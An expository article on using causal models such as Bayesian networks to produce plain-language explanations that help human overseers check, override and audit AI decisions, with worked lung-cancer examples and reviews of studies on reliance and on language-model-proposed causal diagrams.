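# Turning causal models into plain-language explanations for human oversight of AI decisions

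## Causal models, and what a human overseer does with their explanations

A causal model describes which variables influence which others, and how strongly. People can use it to work out what would happen if someone changed one of the variables. Researchers usually draw it as a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Epidemiologists and social scientists routinely use these diagrams to separate causes from coincidences in their data.

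Software can turn a causal model's reasoning into ordinary sentences. A program might report that a patient's risk went up because her X-ray came back positive, and that it would be lower if she did not smoke. Such explanations are useful, at least in principle, wherever a program makes or recommends decisions about people and somebody has to answer for the result. That person, the overseer, checks, overrides or audits the decisions. Whether the explanations help depends on whether the model has the causes right, what the explanations describe, and what the overseer is trying to do with them.

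### A network of five variables

The causal models that researchers have tried to explain are often Bayesian networks, according to the survey *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020). A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows connect variables and never lead from a variable back to itself. Each variable has a table of its probabilities given the values of the variables that point to it.

*Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public* (Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín, 2025) includes a well-known toy example about lung cancer. Arrows run from pollution and smoking to cancer, and from cancer to the X-ray result and dyspnoea (shortness of breath). The figures are illustrative and are not medically authoritative.

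| Variable | What points to it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| High pollution | nothing | 10% |
| Smoker | nothing | 30% |
| Cancer | pollution, smoking | 5% for a smoker in high pollution; 3% for a smoker in low pollution; 2% for a non-smoker in high pollution; 0.1% for a non-smoker in low pollution |
| Positive X-ray | cancer | 90% with cancer, 20% without |
| Dyspnoea | cancer | 65% with cancer, 30% without |

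Multiplying one entry from each of these tables gives the probability of any combination of values. A full list of these probabilities for five yes-or-no variables would need 31 separate numbers, while the network needs only ten.

Start with a patient about whom nothing is known. Her probability of cancer is the average of the four cancer rates, each weighted by the share of people it applies to:

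0.3 × 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.03 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.02 + 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0116, or 1.2%.

Now her X-ray comes back positive. The X-ray is the evidence (a variable whose value is known in this case), and cancer is the target (the variable whose probability we want to know). If 100,000 patients like her were X-rayed, about 1,163 would have cancer, and 90% of those, or 1,047, would have a positive X-ray. So would 20% of the 98,837 patients without cancer, or 19,767. Of the 20,814 patients with positive X-rays, 1,047 would have cancer, so her probability of cancer is 5.0%.

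If she also smokes, her probability of cancer before accounting for the X-ray is higher, at 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.03, or 3.2%. The same X-ray calculation then gives 13%.

*A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks* (Derks and de Waal, 2021) distinguishes three directions for this kind of reasoning. One, predictive reasoning, goes from cause to effect, along the arrows. For example, learning that a patient smokes raises her probability of cancer from 1.2% to 3.2%, which raises the probability of a positive X-ray from 20.8% to 22.2%.

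Diagnostic reasoning goes from effect to cause, against the arrows. For example, the positive X-ray raises the probability of cancer, and it also raises the probability that the patient smokes, from 30% to 32%. Newcomers often miss that an effect can be evidence about its causes. In a quiz that Babakov and colleagues gave before their user study, 15 people answered that an X-ray result could not affect anything else because no arrow leaves it.

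Intercausal reasoning connects two causes of one effect, and it is the hardest to put into words. When nothing is known about a patient's health, the probability of high pollution is 10% whether or not she smokes. A cancer diagnosis raises it to 25%, because pollution is one possible cause. If the patient then turns out to smoke, the probability falls to 16%, because smoking already accounts for the cancer. Statisticians call this drop "explaining away". If she turns out never to have smoked, the probability rises to 69% instead.

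A program that naively puts the step into words will produce something like "high pollution is less likely because the patient smokes". The arithmetic is right, but a reader could easily conclude that smoking reduces pollution. "Because" can introduce either a reason to believe something or a cause of it, and an overseer who has to act needs to know which is meant.

### Observing, intervening, and asking what would have been

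In *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, Pearl (2019) sorts questions into a hierarchy of association (seeing), intervention (doing) and counterfactuals (imagining). All the figures so far concern seeing, or what a doctor should believe after learning a fact.

An intervention sets a variable's value from outside, whereas an observation only records it. Suppose a technician tampers with the X-ray machine so that it reads positive for everybody. The result no longer depends on whether the patient has cancer, so the analyst deletes the arrow from cancer to the X-ray, fixes the X-ray at positive and recalculates the probability of cancer. It stays at 1.2%. Pearl writes this probability as P(cancer | do(X-ray positive)) to distinguish it from P(cancer | X-ray positive), the probability of cancer given an observed positive X-ray, which is 5.0%.

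No arrow enters the smoking variable, so there is nothing to delete, and making people smoke gives the same 3.2% cancer rate as observing that they smoke. Making everyone stop would lower the rate to 0.29%. Observing and intervening give the same result here because the toy model is so simple. If the diagram included, say, a type of job that leads people both to smoke and to breathe in asbestos, the cancer rate among smokers would overstate the effect of smoking itself.

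Cox (2021), in *Information Structures for Causally Explainable Decisions*, gives an example of a variable that predicts an outcome but can't be used to change it. In a dataset that does not record smoking, nicotine-stained fingers may predict lung cancer quite well, but cleaning them would not prevent the disease.

This is also why a Bayesian network is a causal model only if its arrows stand for causes. Babakov and colleagues note that in many networks learned from data, the arrows only indicate dependence. Cox points out that a network can usually represent the same joint probabilities with an arrow pointing either way.

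The cancer example can be reduced to two variables, cancer and the X-ray, with the arrow drawn from the X-ray to cancer. In this reversed network, the probability of a positive X-ray is 20.8%, and the probability of cancer is 5.0% after a positive result and 0.15% after a negative one. The network gives the same answers as the original to every question about observations, but anyone who took it for a causal model would conclude that rigging the machine to give a positive result raises a patient's risk of cancer to 5.0%. No number of further records of the same kind would expose the mistake, because both networks fit them equally well. Exposing it takes an experiment or outside knowledge, in this case that X-ray films do not cause tumours.

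A counterfactual question asks how a particular case would have turned out if something about it had been different. For example, would a patient who has cancer and is short of breath be breathing normally if she did not have cancer? Karimi (2026), in *Position*, sets out the standard three-step procedure for answering such questions. The analyst first uses what happened to infer the background circumstances of the case, then changes the variable in question, and then works out the consequence while keeping those circumstances fixed.

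The probability tables do not contain enough information for that first step. Suppose 1,000 patients have cancer. According to the tables, 650 of them are short of breath, and 300 would be short of breath without cancer. The tables do not show how many of the 300 are also among the 650. If all of them are, then cancer made the difference for the other 350, and the answer for our patient is 350 out of 650, or 54%. If none of them are, the answer is 100%, although this would require cancer to relieve breathlessness in 300 people. An analyst who assumes that cancer never relieves breathlessness gets 54%. Without such an assumption, any figure from 54% to 100% is compatible with the network.

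Pearl's structural causal models replace each probability table with an equation that takes the causes and the background circumstances as inputs. Given the equations, every counterfactual has a definite answer. But someone still has to justify the equations, and the data are often not enough to do so.

Explanations in this field are often causal or counterfactual. A causal explanation attributes an outcome or decision to a named factor, as in "she is short of breath because she has cancer." A counterfactual explanation describes how the outcome or decision would have differed had the factor been different. The 54% is a reason to be cautious about both. Although cancer more than doubles the probability of breathlessness in this network, the causal explanation above could be wrong for nearly half the patients to whom it seems to apply.

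### What the explanation describes

Suppose a clinic uses a program that takes two facts about each patient, smoking status and the X-ray result, and orders a CT scan whenever the probability of cancer exceeds 10%. A smoker with a positive X-ray has a 13% probability, so she gets the scan. An explanation of what happened to her may describe any of three things, and much confusion comes from not specifying which.

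An explanation may describe a causal model that makes the decision. The survey *Machine Reasoning Explainability* describes how to extend a causal Bayesian network with decision variables and utility variables, which record how good or bad each outcome would be, so that the network can select an action. Cox calls the same construction an influence diagram. In the clinic, the threshold of 10% amounts to treating a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary scan. Here an explanation can be exact, because the model it describes is the one that made the decision. For example, if the patient's file had listed her as a non-smoker, the program would have calculated a 1.3% probability of cancer and would not have ordered a scan.

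An explanation may instead describe a causal model of the world in which the decision acts. Suppose a clerk mistakenly enters a positive X-ray in the file of a smoker who never had one. The program computes a 13% probability of cancer and orders the scan. Her actual probability is still 3.2%, because typing a word into a file is an intervention and gives no information about her lungs. It is therefore true that "the positive X-ray entry caused the scan" but false that "the positive X-ray entry means she is at higher risk." The same network can produce both statements, and they look similar on a screen.

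*Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024), where XAI is short for explainable AI, separates questions about a model from questions about the process being modelled, and warns that people can easily take the causal wording of common explanation methods for claims about the world. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (2024) notes that many methods alter a model's input and observe the output, and that an effect found this way does not in general indicate causation in real life. Such effects can still be used to check the model. If the inputs that affect the output are the ones domain experts already know to be direct causes, that is some evidence that the model's logic is sound, and a mismatch is a reason to examine the model more closely.

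Loan decisions are the awkward case because the bank uses its scoring model to make them. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* observes that a statement about such a model is therefore also a statement about a small part of the world. "With €5,000 more income you would have got the loan" may be accurate about the score, but the applicant may not be able to act on it. If she earns the extra money by changing jobs, and the bank also scores length of employment, her application may score no better. Karimi has argued for this reason that counterfactual explanations need a causal model of how the applicant's circumstances affect one another, as well as a description of the scoring rule.

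Finally, an explanation may describe a causal approximation of an opaque system. If the clinic replaced its network with a large neural network, an analyst could fit a small causal model, called a surrogate, to the neural network's inputs and outputs and then explain the surrogate. The question is then how accurately the explanation describes what the neural network computed, which is called its faithfulness.

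Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) press this objection in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*. They argue that if the surrogate matched the original completely, the original would not be opaque, so any surrogate worth having must be either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. This conclusion seems too strong, because a simplification can leave out nearly everything and still be right about one point, such as that the patient's postcode never affects the result, which may be all an overseer needs.

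Their worry does apply fully to surrogates that analysts have compared with the original only on ordinary cases. Suppose every smoker in the clinic's files also has a prescription for nicotine patches. If the surrogate relies on smoking and the opaque system relies on the prescription field, the two will agree until someone changes one field without the other. Testing a surrogate therefore requires intervening on the inputs as well as checking for a high rate of agreement.

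A more direct route is to trace causes inside the opaque system itself. Karimi considers this an exact form of causal discovery because every step of the computation can be inspected, but notes that people cannot follow billions of small components. Researchers would have to group the components into a few higher-level variables that people can understand, which is called causal abstraction.

Karimi goes further and claims that access to the true causal model is both sufficient and necessary for explaining AI systems. The sufficiency claim is nearly true by definition, because Karimi counts an answer as accurate and complete only when it matches what the true model implies. The article's way of sorting questions is more practical for an overseer. "Why are most successful applicants male?" is about the world, a question about how much weight a feature carries is about the model, and "How can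 I change my loan rejection?" is about a single decision. An explanation system that answers a different kind of question from the one the overseer asked will mislead, even if every sentence is correct.

### Checking, overriding and auditing

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) define human oversight as supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with the authority to influence its operations or effects. They argue that an overseer is effective only if they have the power to change something that matters, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the intention to do the job properly. Explanations mainly affect the overseer's knowledge. They do not help an overseer whose stop button does not work or whose organisation ignores their objections by default.

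What the overseer needs to know differs with the task.

**Checking a case** means judging whether a particular decision is sound before relying on it. The overseer must know which facts the system used, whether they are right, and whether a missing fact would change the result. A good explanation would expose an error like the clerk's at once, because it would mention an X-ray and the overseer could see that there wasn't one.

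Missing facts are harder to spot. Derks and de Waal review a measure for them called the same-decision probability, the probability that the decision would stand if the unknown information came in. Suppose nobody has asked the smoker with a genuine positive X-ray about her breathing. If she is short of breath, her probability of cancer rises from 13% to 24% and the scan goes ahead. If she is not, it falls to 7%, which is under the threshold. Given what is known about her, the chance that she is short of breath is only 35%, so asking would probably reverse the decision. Asking about pollution would not change it, because the answer would put her at either 12% or 19%, and she would get the scan in both cases. An overseer who is told only "positive X-ray and smoker" would not learn that the decision depends on her breathing.

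**Overriding a case** means replacing the system's decision with a different one, so the overseer needs to know what effect each alternative would have in the world. Cox lists the ingredients of a properly explained decision: the possible actions, the outcomes people prefer, the effect of each action on the probability of those outcomes, and the acceptable risks and trade-offs. The lung cancer network contains almost none of this, and has no variables for the scan, treatment or survival. It can be used to explain fully why the program ordered a scan and still be of little use to a doctor deciding whether to cancel it for a frail patient.

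The power to override is also the part of oversight that legislators tend to write into law. Under the EU's AI Act, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers of high-risk systems must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output.

**Auditing many cases** means looking for patterns in a record of decisions, usually after the fact. An auditor needs to know how often a factor made the difference, for whom, and whether there was a good reason for it. A pattern can be a problem even when each individual explanation is sound. For example, the clinic's program never orders a scan for a non-smoker, because even with a positive X-ray a non-smoker's risk of cancer reaches only 1.3%, well below the 10% threshold. That explanation holds up in any single file, but non-smokers account for 17% of all the cancers in the network, and the program will send none of them for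 a scan. The auditor can find this only by examining the whole record. Judging whether it is acceptable also requires a view about the world, including what could be done for non-smokers that would be worth the cost.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which experts in psychology and computer science oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to find the errors in two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test individually and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier with more selective approaches, such as working out where the AI was weak and looking for undeserved points there, or concentrating on borderline cases. The workshops did not measure whether these approaches caught more errors. Selecting cases this way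 requires knowing how the system behaves in general, which explanations of individual answers do not provide.

### Overreliance and underreliance

An overseer can fail by accepting a wrong AI decision (overreliance) or by rejecting a right one (underreliance). These definitions come from *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on the subject by Raees and Papangelis (2026). Both terms describe behavior, whereas trust is an attitude. Raees and Papangelis stress that a person can report high trust without being any better at telling good advice from bad.

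An invented example shows why both failures need to be counted. An AI system decides 100 yes-or-no cases and gets 20 wrong. An overseer reviews all 100 without explanations in one scenario and with them in another. Because each case has only two possible answers, overriding a wrong decision corrects it and overriding a right one makes it wrong.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
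| AI wrong, overseer overrides | 10 | 6 |
| AI wrong, overseer accepts (overreliance) | 10 | 14 |
| AI right, overseer overrides (underreliance) | 8 | 2 |
| AI right, overseer accepts | 72 | 78 |
| Correct in the end | 82 | 84 |

With the explanations, the overseer gets 84 cases right instead of 82, compared with 80 for the AI alone. But the overseer now catches only 6 of the AI's 20 errors, down from 10. Accuracy improves only because the overseer overrides fewer correct decisions. If the organisation employs the overseer to catch errors, the explanations have made that person worse at the job, and a report that gave only the accuracy figures would make this look like progress.

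Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, analyse the general form of this pattern and show that an intervention can raise accuracy solely by making people accept more of the AI's recommendations, even if they get no better at telling correct recommendations from incorrect ones. If the AI is right more than half the time, an overseer who chooses at random which recommendations to accept will do better by accepting more of them. Acceptance in the example rises from 82 cases to 92, so we should expect some gain in accuracy from that alone.

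The overseer in the example is still thinking, though. With explanations, the overrides are fewer but more often justified, at 6 out of 8 (75%) compared with 10 out of 18 (56%) without them. Schoeffer and colleagues propose a score for the quality of reliance, which runs from 0 for the worst accuracy attainable at a given number of acceptances to 1 for the best. The overseer's score also rises, from 0.56 to 0.75. A single summary number, even a carefully designed one, can therefore improve while more of the AI's errors get through.

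The terms are not quite settled. Schoeffer and colleagues also define overreliance across all decisions together, so that an overseer over-relies when he accepts a larger share of decisions than the share that are correct. By this definition, an overseer who accepts exactly 80 of the 100 decisions does not over-rely, even if some of those 80 are wrong. Raees and Papangelis describe another approach, in which participants decide on their own before seeing the AI's advice. Researchers can then leave out cases where the person and the AI independently made the same mistake, since the advice changed nothing there. Counting case by case, as in the table, is the simplest method and the closest to what an overseer has to do, but it cannot show whether the AI's advice caused a mistake or the person would have made it anyway.

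Which column of the table is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. With explanations, the overseer misses 4 more AI errors and makes 6 fewer wrongful overrides. The explanations are therefore worth having only if a missed AI error does less than one and a half times the harm of a wrongful override. In the clinic, where the threshold is set as if a missed cancer were nine times as bad as a needless scan, four extra missed cancers would far outweigh six needless scans avoided.

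## Checking whether the model supports causal statements

Suppose a program reports a 5.0% probability of cancer for a patient with a positive X-ray and adds, "If the X-ray had been negative, the reported probability would have been 0.15%." The sentence is true because the lung cancer network would have calculated that probability. But it is useless as advice, since changing the X-ray image would not change the disease. Few readers would mistake this sentence for advice, but they might well take a similar one about a blood marker or a bank balance as a recommendation.

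### What people conclude from a counterfactual

Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested this with salary predictions in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*. In their first experiment, 93 people imagined advising a friend who wanted to earn more. They considered nine features, including having an advanced degree, owning an office plant and renting a penthouse.

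A control group heard nothing about AI. A second group learned that an AI system used these features and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group also read a counterfactual explanation for each feature, for example that the system would have predicted £30,000 or more if Tom had owned an office plant. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how strongly they expected people with each feature to earn more and how strongly they would recommend that Tom acquire it.

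The explanations led people to recommend acting on the features more strongly than either of the other groups did. Education and employment sector were exceptions, probably because people already recommended acting on those. The group with explanations did not think the features were better predictors of salary than the group that saw only the prediction did.

The effect was small, as a person's group accounted for about 3% of the variation in the ratings. Tešić and Hahn considered the experiment underpowered, so they ran a second one with 271 people. It repeated the three conditions, and half the participants also read a warning that correlation does not show causation. For the groups with an AI system, the warning added that such systems learn correlations.

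The groups without a warning reproduced the main result. Among people who saw explanations, the warning weakened recommendations (p = .01) to a level statistically indistinguishable from that of people who saw only the prediction. Tešić and Hahn do not give the size of the drop in points. The recommendations still exceeded those of both control groups, so the warning did not fully undo the effect of hearing about the AI system.

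Tešić and Hahn attribute the shift to the counterfactual explanations alone. But people who read those explanations also learned that each feature could flip the prediction by itself, and no group received that information in different words, so the "if he had" phrasing may be responsible for only part of the effect. The participants were members of the public advising a fictional friend and had no automated decisions to check. The result matters most for an overseer who is considering overriding a decision, because they have to judge what an action would achieve.

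### Checking the arrows

If a model cannot support causal claims, the fallback is a warning. Someone has to examine the model's arrows to find out whether it can.

The first check is where each arrow in the causal diagram came from. It may come from an experiment, an expert, a learning algorithm or a language model, and the finished diagram looks the same in every case. In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) built a diagram of facial attributes from a collection of celebrity photographs. Software detected which attributes went together, and a language model chose most of the arrows' directions. One arrow ran from gender to smiling. Bjøru and colleagues note that society's expectations might lead men and women to smile at different rates, in which case the arrow is a fair simplification. The arrow is wrong if the link instead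 comes from how somebody selected the photographs, and it is impossible to tell from the photographs which explanation is correct.

Learned arrows need particular care because data on two variables alone cannot determine which way the arrow between them should point, as the reversed X-ray network showed.

More variables can help determine which way the arrows point. In the example of explaining away, pollution and smoking are unrelated among patients in general but related among patients with cancer. If there are no hidden variables, this happens only when both arrows point into cancer. The X-ray result, by contrast, is related to smoking among patients in general, and the relationship disappears once we know who has cancer. If the X-ray result were a cause of cancer, it would follow the same pattern as pollution, so it must be an effect of cancer.

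This takes a lot of data, since only about one patient in 100 has cancer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues gave three standard learning algorithms 100 records from the lung cancer network (*Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models*, 2025). The network has four arrows, and each algorithm made four errors, the same number as a diagram with no arrows would have.

The next check is for causes missing from the diagram. Suppose many smokers work in a dusty trade that itself causes cancer, and the clinic's records do not include occupation. The figures below are invented, but they reproduce the cancer rates in the original network exactly.

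| | Share working in the trade | Cancer rate in the trade | Cancer rate outside it | Overall cancer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 40% | 6.5% | 1% | 3.2% |
| Non-smokers | 5% | 3.9% | 0.1% | 0.29% |

According to the original network, 3.2% of people would get cancer if everybody smoked and 0.29% if nobody did. But 15.5% of the population works in the trade and would keep working there whatever happened to smoking. Once we account for that, the two rates are 1.9% and 0.69%, so smoking multiplies the risk by 2.7, compared with 11 in the original network.

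Omitting the trade distorts statements about individuals even more. If smoking never prevents cancer, the original network gives a 91% probability that a smoker with cancer would have avoided it by not smoking. With the trade included, the probability is 49%, because most smokers with cancer work in the trade and many of them would have developed cancer anyway. More records of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

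The third thing to look for is therefore outside support. A randomised experiment is the strongest kind, because random assignment breaks the link between a factor and its usual causes, including ones nobody has thought of. But researchers can't assign people to smoke, for example, so many diagrams rest on expert opinion, and experts disagree. One of the diagrams in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025) covers Alzheimer's disease and came from five specialists. They kept every arrow that at least two of them supported, so three of the five may have left out an arrow that appears in the final version. In a study of bus delays in Sweden, experts listed only the arrows that had to exist and the ones that could not, which gives a reader a better idea of what is known.

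Finally, the developer should redo the calculation behind the intended statement under every diagram that is still plausible. In the example, "smoking raises the risk of cancer" holds whether or not the diagram includes the dusty trade, so the program can output it. The program should not output "smoking multiplies the risk by 11" until somebody has ruled out the trade.

The wording of an explanation can then follow from what the checks have established.

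| Sentence | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| "The program reported 5.0% because the file records a positive X-ray." | The program calculates its figure from that entry. |
| "A positive X-ray is a sign of cancer." | The two go together in patients like this one. |
| "Smoking raises the risk of cancer." | The arrow stands for a cause, and no missing common cause explains the link away. |
| "She has cancer because she smokes." | All of the above for smoking, plus a justified assumption about what would have happened to her otherwise. |

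A purely predictive model can support the first two sentences. The first can use "because" as long as it is clearly about the program.

### Diagrams proposed by language models

Drawing a causal diagram by hand is slow, so developers increasingly ask a language model to propose one from the names of the variables. These proposals can be very accurate for well-known diagrams but much less so for newer ones. Srivastava and colleagues scored proposals from 0 to 1, deducting for missing and invented arrows. A language model scored 0.93 on Asia, an old eight-variable network about lung disease, but 0.54 on the newer Alzheimer's diagram, which has 11 variables. Using its proposal as a starting point for a data-driven algorithm raised the latter score to 0.67.

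Memory probably explains much of the gap. When Srivastava and colleagues gave a language model only the name of the lung cancer network, it listed all five variables and all four arrows. It could do almost none of this for the new diagrams.

Zhang and colleagues argue that their models were reasoning rather than recalling the networks from memory. On the larger networks, OpenAI's o3 did worse when it received only the variables' names, and putting the variables in a random order made little difference on most of them. But on the two small lung disease networks, o3 was almost perfect from the names alone, so those results are consistent with either reasoning or recall.

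Results are worse in larger tests. In *CausalGraphBench*, Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín (2025) collected 35 published diagrams and asked GPT-4o to reconstruct them from descriptions of the variables. With a single request per diagram, GPT-4o made about 0.65 errors per true arrow on diagrams of up to 10 variables and 1.0 on the whole collection, the same score a blank diagram would get. It found about a third of the true arrows and added roughly as many false ones.

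Asking about one pair of variables at a time gave worse results, with 1.5 false arrows for every true one on the small diagrams. A likely reason is that a pair shown alone doesn't show whether the influence passes through another variable. For example, smoking and a positive X-ray go together, but only the full list of variables shows that cancer comes between them.

Zhang and colleagues tested nine language models on a recent 15-variable network about the consequences of Covid. The network has 34 arrows, so a blank diagram would have 34 errors. All nine models did worse, averaging between 40 and 47 errors, even though the scoring ignored reversed arrows wherever data could not have revealed the direction. Three standard algorithms, using 100 records and no language model, made between 29 and 36 errors.

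These language models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. *CauSciBench* (2026) tests the broader skill of carrying out a causal analysis, from choosing variables to interpreting the result. In its evaluation of seven frontier models on more than 300 questions, the models did consistently worse on real datasets. Some apparent errors may also come from flaws in the benchmark. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Consistency evaluation of benchmarks used for causal discovery* that the "correct" diagrams become outdated as research advances, which distorts tests of language models in particular.

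Language models seem more useful for estimating probabilities once someone else has chosen the arrows in the network. Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025) tested this on 80 published networks in *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*. The models' estimates were better than random or uniform probability tables, and improved further when combined with data.

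The method treats a language model's estimate as if it came from a number of imaginary patients. Suppose the model estimates a 5% cancer rate for smokers in high pollution, and the developer gives this estimate the weight of 80 patients. If the clinic has records of 20 such people, two of them with cancer, the combined estimate is (80 × 0.05 + 2) / 100, or 6%. Adjusting the probabilities this way does not correct a wrong arrow in the causal model.

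The harm from a wrong arrow depends on the kind of error. A reversed arrow can leave every prediction unchanged but make the advice wrong, as in the X-ray example. An invented arrow adds a false cause to the explanation, but a knowledgeable overseer has a chance of noticing it.

A missing arrow is harder to catch than a false one, and GPT-4o left out twice as many arrows as it wrongly included. If the lung cancer network lacked the arrow from pollution to cancer, it would give a non-smoker in a heavily polluted area a 0.29% risk of cancer, when her risk is 2%. Its explanations would never mention pollution, and the overseer could not tell from the text that something was missing.

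### Causal approximations of opaque systems

If an opaque system makes the decisions, a causal approximation of it also has to be faithful to that system, and its measured faithfulness depends heavily on the analyst's method. The surrogate that relied on smoking and the real system that relied on nicotine patch prescriptions might make the same decision on all 1,000 files in an archive. But if the analyst changes "smoker" to "non-smoker" in the files of 100 smokers with positive X-rays and leaves the prescriptions alone, the surrogate cancels all 100 scans and the real system cancels none. Their agreement under intervention is therefore zero.

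A photograph, unlike a file, has no age field that can be easily edited. The framework of Bjøru and colleagues deals with this by combining three parts: the opaque classifier, a causal model of concepts that people understand, and an image generator that redraws a photograph to match a changed concept. They tried it on a classifier that judges whether a face is young or old.

To measure how age affects the classifier's decision about one woman, the researchers changed her from young to old in the causal model and calculated how likely she would then be to have grey hair or glasses. They generated the corresponding pictures and ran the classifier on each. The probability that the change would have been enough to flip the decision was 12.1%. The classifier still labelled her young when only her face had aged, but labelled her old once grey hair or glasses were added. An analysis that left out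 the arrows from age to hair and glasses would therefore have given 0%.

The real classifier classifies every picture, so no substitute model is needed, but the causal model or the pictures can still be wrong. Bjøru and colleagues state the assumptions behind each part and calculate how much the answer could change, rather than reducing faithfulness to one score.

Their range, like the range of 54% to 100% for the breathless patient, runs from the lowest to the highest answer compatible with the arrows and the data. In one test, they took young women without makeup whom a second classifier had rated unattractive and asked how often adding makeup would change that rating. The answer was 41.0%, with a range from 40.1% to 44.2%. Treating all the concepts as unrelated gave 35.3%, well below the range. The range is calculated on the assumption that the arrows are right, so a narrow range is not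 evidence that they are.

Redrawing the picture can also give results that contradict simpler methods. TCAV, an established technique, measures whether a small push towards a concept inside the network raises the classifier's score. A push towards arched eyebrows raised the attractiveness score in 99.5% of pictures of women. But when Bjøru and colleagues redrew the eyebrows of young women, the verdict changed in only 3.4% of cases. The results differ partly because a score can rise without crossing the threshold that changes the verdict. Bjøru and colleagues suggest that TCAV also picks up other features that tend to accompany arched eyebrows.

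The generated pictures are the less reliable part. Adding grey hair changed the classification from young to old for 58% of men and 18% of women, which an auditor might reasonably take as a sign of bias. But the generator drew grey hair poorly, perhaps because the collection contained few examples, so the classifier may have been reacting partly to flaws in the images. Bjøru and colleagues checked the generator's output only by eye. An auditor would need to repeat the comparison on real photographs of people before and after their hair turned grey, or at least on much better generated ones.

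## Choosing which causes to mention

A causal model that passes these checks usually supports far more true statements than an overseer would want to read. In the lung cancer network, only one path connects any two variables, so a program could describe every path. ALARM, a network for interpreting monitor readings during surgery, has 37 variables, and several paths may connect one reading to a diagnosis. The software has to choose a few paths to describe, and the overseer cannot question a factor that is not shown.

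*Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language* (Hennessy, Bugarín and Reiter, 2020) reviewed earlier attempts and found it still unclear which information from a network is best to give users. Most methods select the findings that most changed the probability of the target. Some of those findings are effects of the target, such as an X-ray result when the target is a disease, so they can't all be presented as causes.

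### Following effects and comparing stories

Henrion and Druzdzel (2013, first published in 1990) began *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning* by recording people thinking aloud about small puzzles. In one, Harry starts sneezing in a new acquaintance's house, either because he is getting a cold or because a cat has set off an allergy. He notices small paw prints on the furniture, and later hears a small dog barking next door. Most people could say fairly easily that the paw prints make a cold less likely and that the barking makes it more likely again.

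Some people reasoned from one event to the next. For example, barking means there is a dog, and the dog explains the paw prints. That makes a cat less likely, which makes an allergy less likely, so a cold is the better explanation for the sneezing. Henrion and Druzdzel propose imitating this reasoning by marking each arrow in the causal model with a plus or a minus and multiplying the signs along the path.

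When an observed effect has two possible causes, a separate rule determines whether finding one makes the other more or less likely. The rule multiplies the probability of the effect when both causes are present by its probability when neither is, then compares the result with the product of its probabilities under each cause alone. If the first product is smaller, finding one cause makes the other less likely. For cancer, 0.05 × 0.001 is less than 0.03 × 0.02, so evidence of smoking makes pollution less likely, or "explains it away". If the first product is larger, finding one cause makes the other more likely. For example, fire needs both fuel and a spark, so somebody who sees smoke and then finds fuel has more reason to suspect a spark.

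Signs show the direction of an effect but not its size. The method also requires yes-or-no variables and a network with only one path between any two of them.

More often, the people in the recordings made up a few complete stories and compared them. Henrion and Druzdzel's program does this too. When the only evidence is that Harry sneezed, it lists "cold and no cat" at 47% and "no cold, and a cat causing an allergy" at 48%. Less likely stories that include a cold bring the total probability of a cold to 52%. Two to four stories often account for most of the probability, so the list can be short. But ranking stories by probability can hide the one that matters most. Henrion and Druzdzel suggest that in medicine, an unlikely story that ends in death may deserve to be listed before a likelier one with less interesting consequences.

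A complete story also contains details that have little to do with the question. In Derks and de Waal's example of a breathless patient in the Asia network, the most probable story includes the patient's travel history and X-ray result. An alternative, the "most relevant explanation", consists of only the few variables that best account for the observation. Bronchitis alone scores 6.1 and smoking alone scores 1.7, so the explanation includes bronchitis and leaves out smoking. That suits a doctor treating the breathlessness, but not one who wants to prevent it from coming back.

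### Finding the influential evidence

Another approach is to measure how much each finding matters. INSITE, a program that Henri Suermondt developed in the early 1990s, removes one finding at a time and recalculates the probability of the target. *BANTER* (Haddawy, Jacobson and Kahn, 1997) describes a teaching program that does the reverse, starting with no findings and adding each one by itself.

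Consider a smoker with a positive X-ray who is not short of breath. Her probability of cancer is 6.9%.

| Finding | Probability with this finding alone (1.2% with none) | Probability without this finding (6.9% with all three) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive X-ray | 5.0% | 1.6% |
| Smoker | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| Not short of breath | 0.6% | 13% |

Here both approaches count the X-ray and the smoking towards cancer and the normal breathing against it. In other cases they can give very different answers, because removing a finding tests whether the result depends on it, while adding it tests whether it would be enough by itself.

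Haddawy and colleagues give numerical examples of both failures. Suppose either of two findings raises a probability from 10% to 80%, and both together raise it to 81%. Removing either one barely changes the probability, so INSITE flags neither, and the overseer sees a high probability with no reason for it. For the second failure, suppose one finding alone leaves the probability at 10%, another alone raises it to 20%, and the two together lower it to 1%. BANTER would ignore the first finding, although adding it to the second lowers the probability from 20% to 1%. The second pattern can occur when one cause explains away another.

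Testing every combination of findings would avoid both mistakes, but 20 findings have more than a million combinations.

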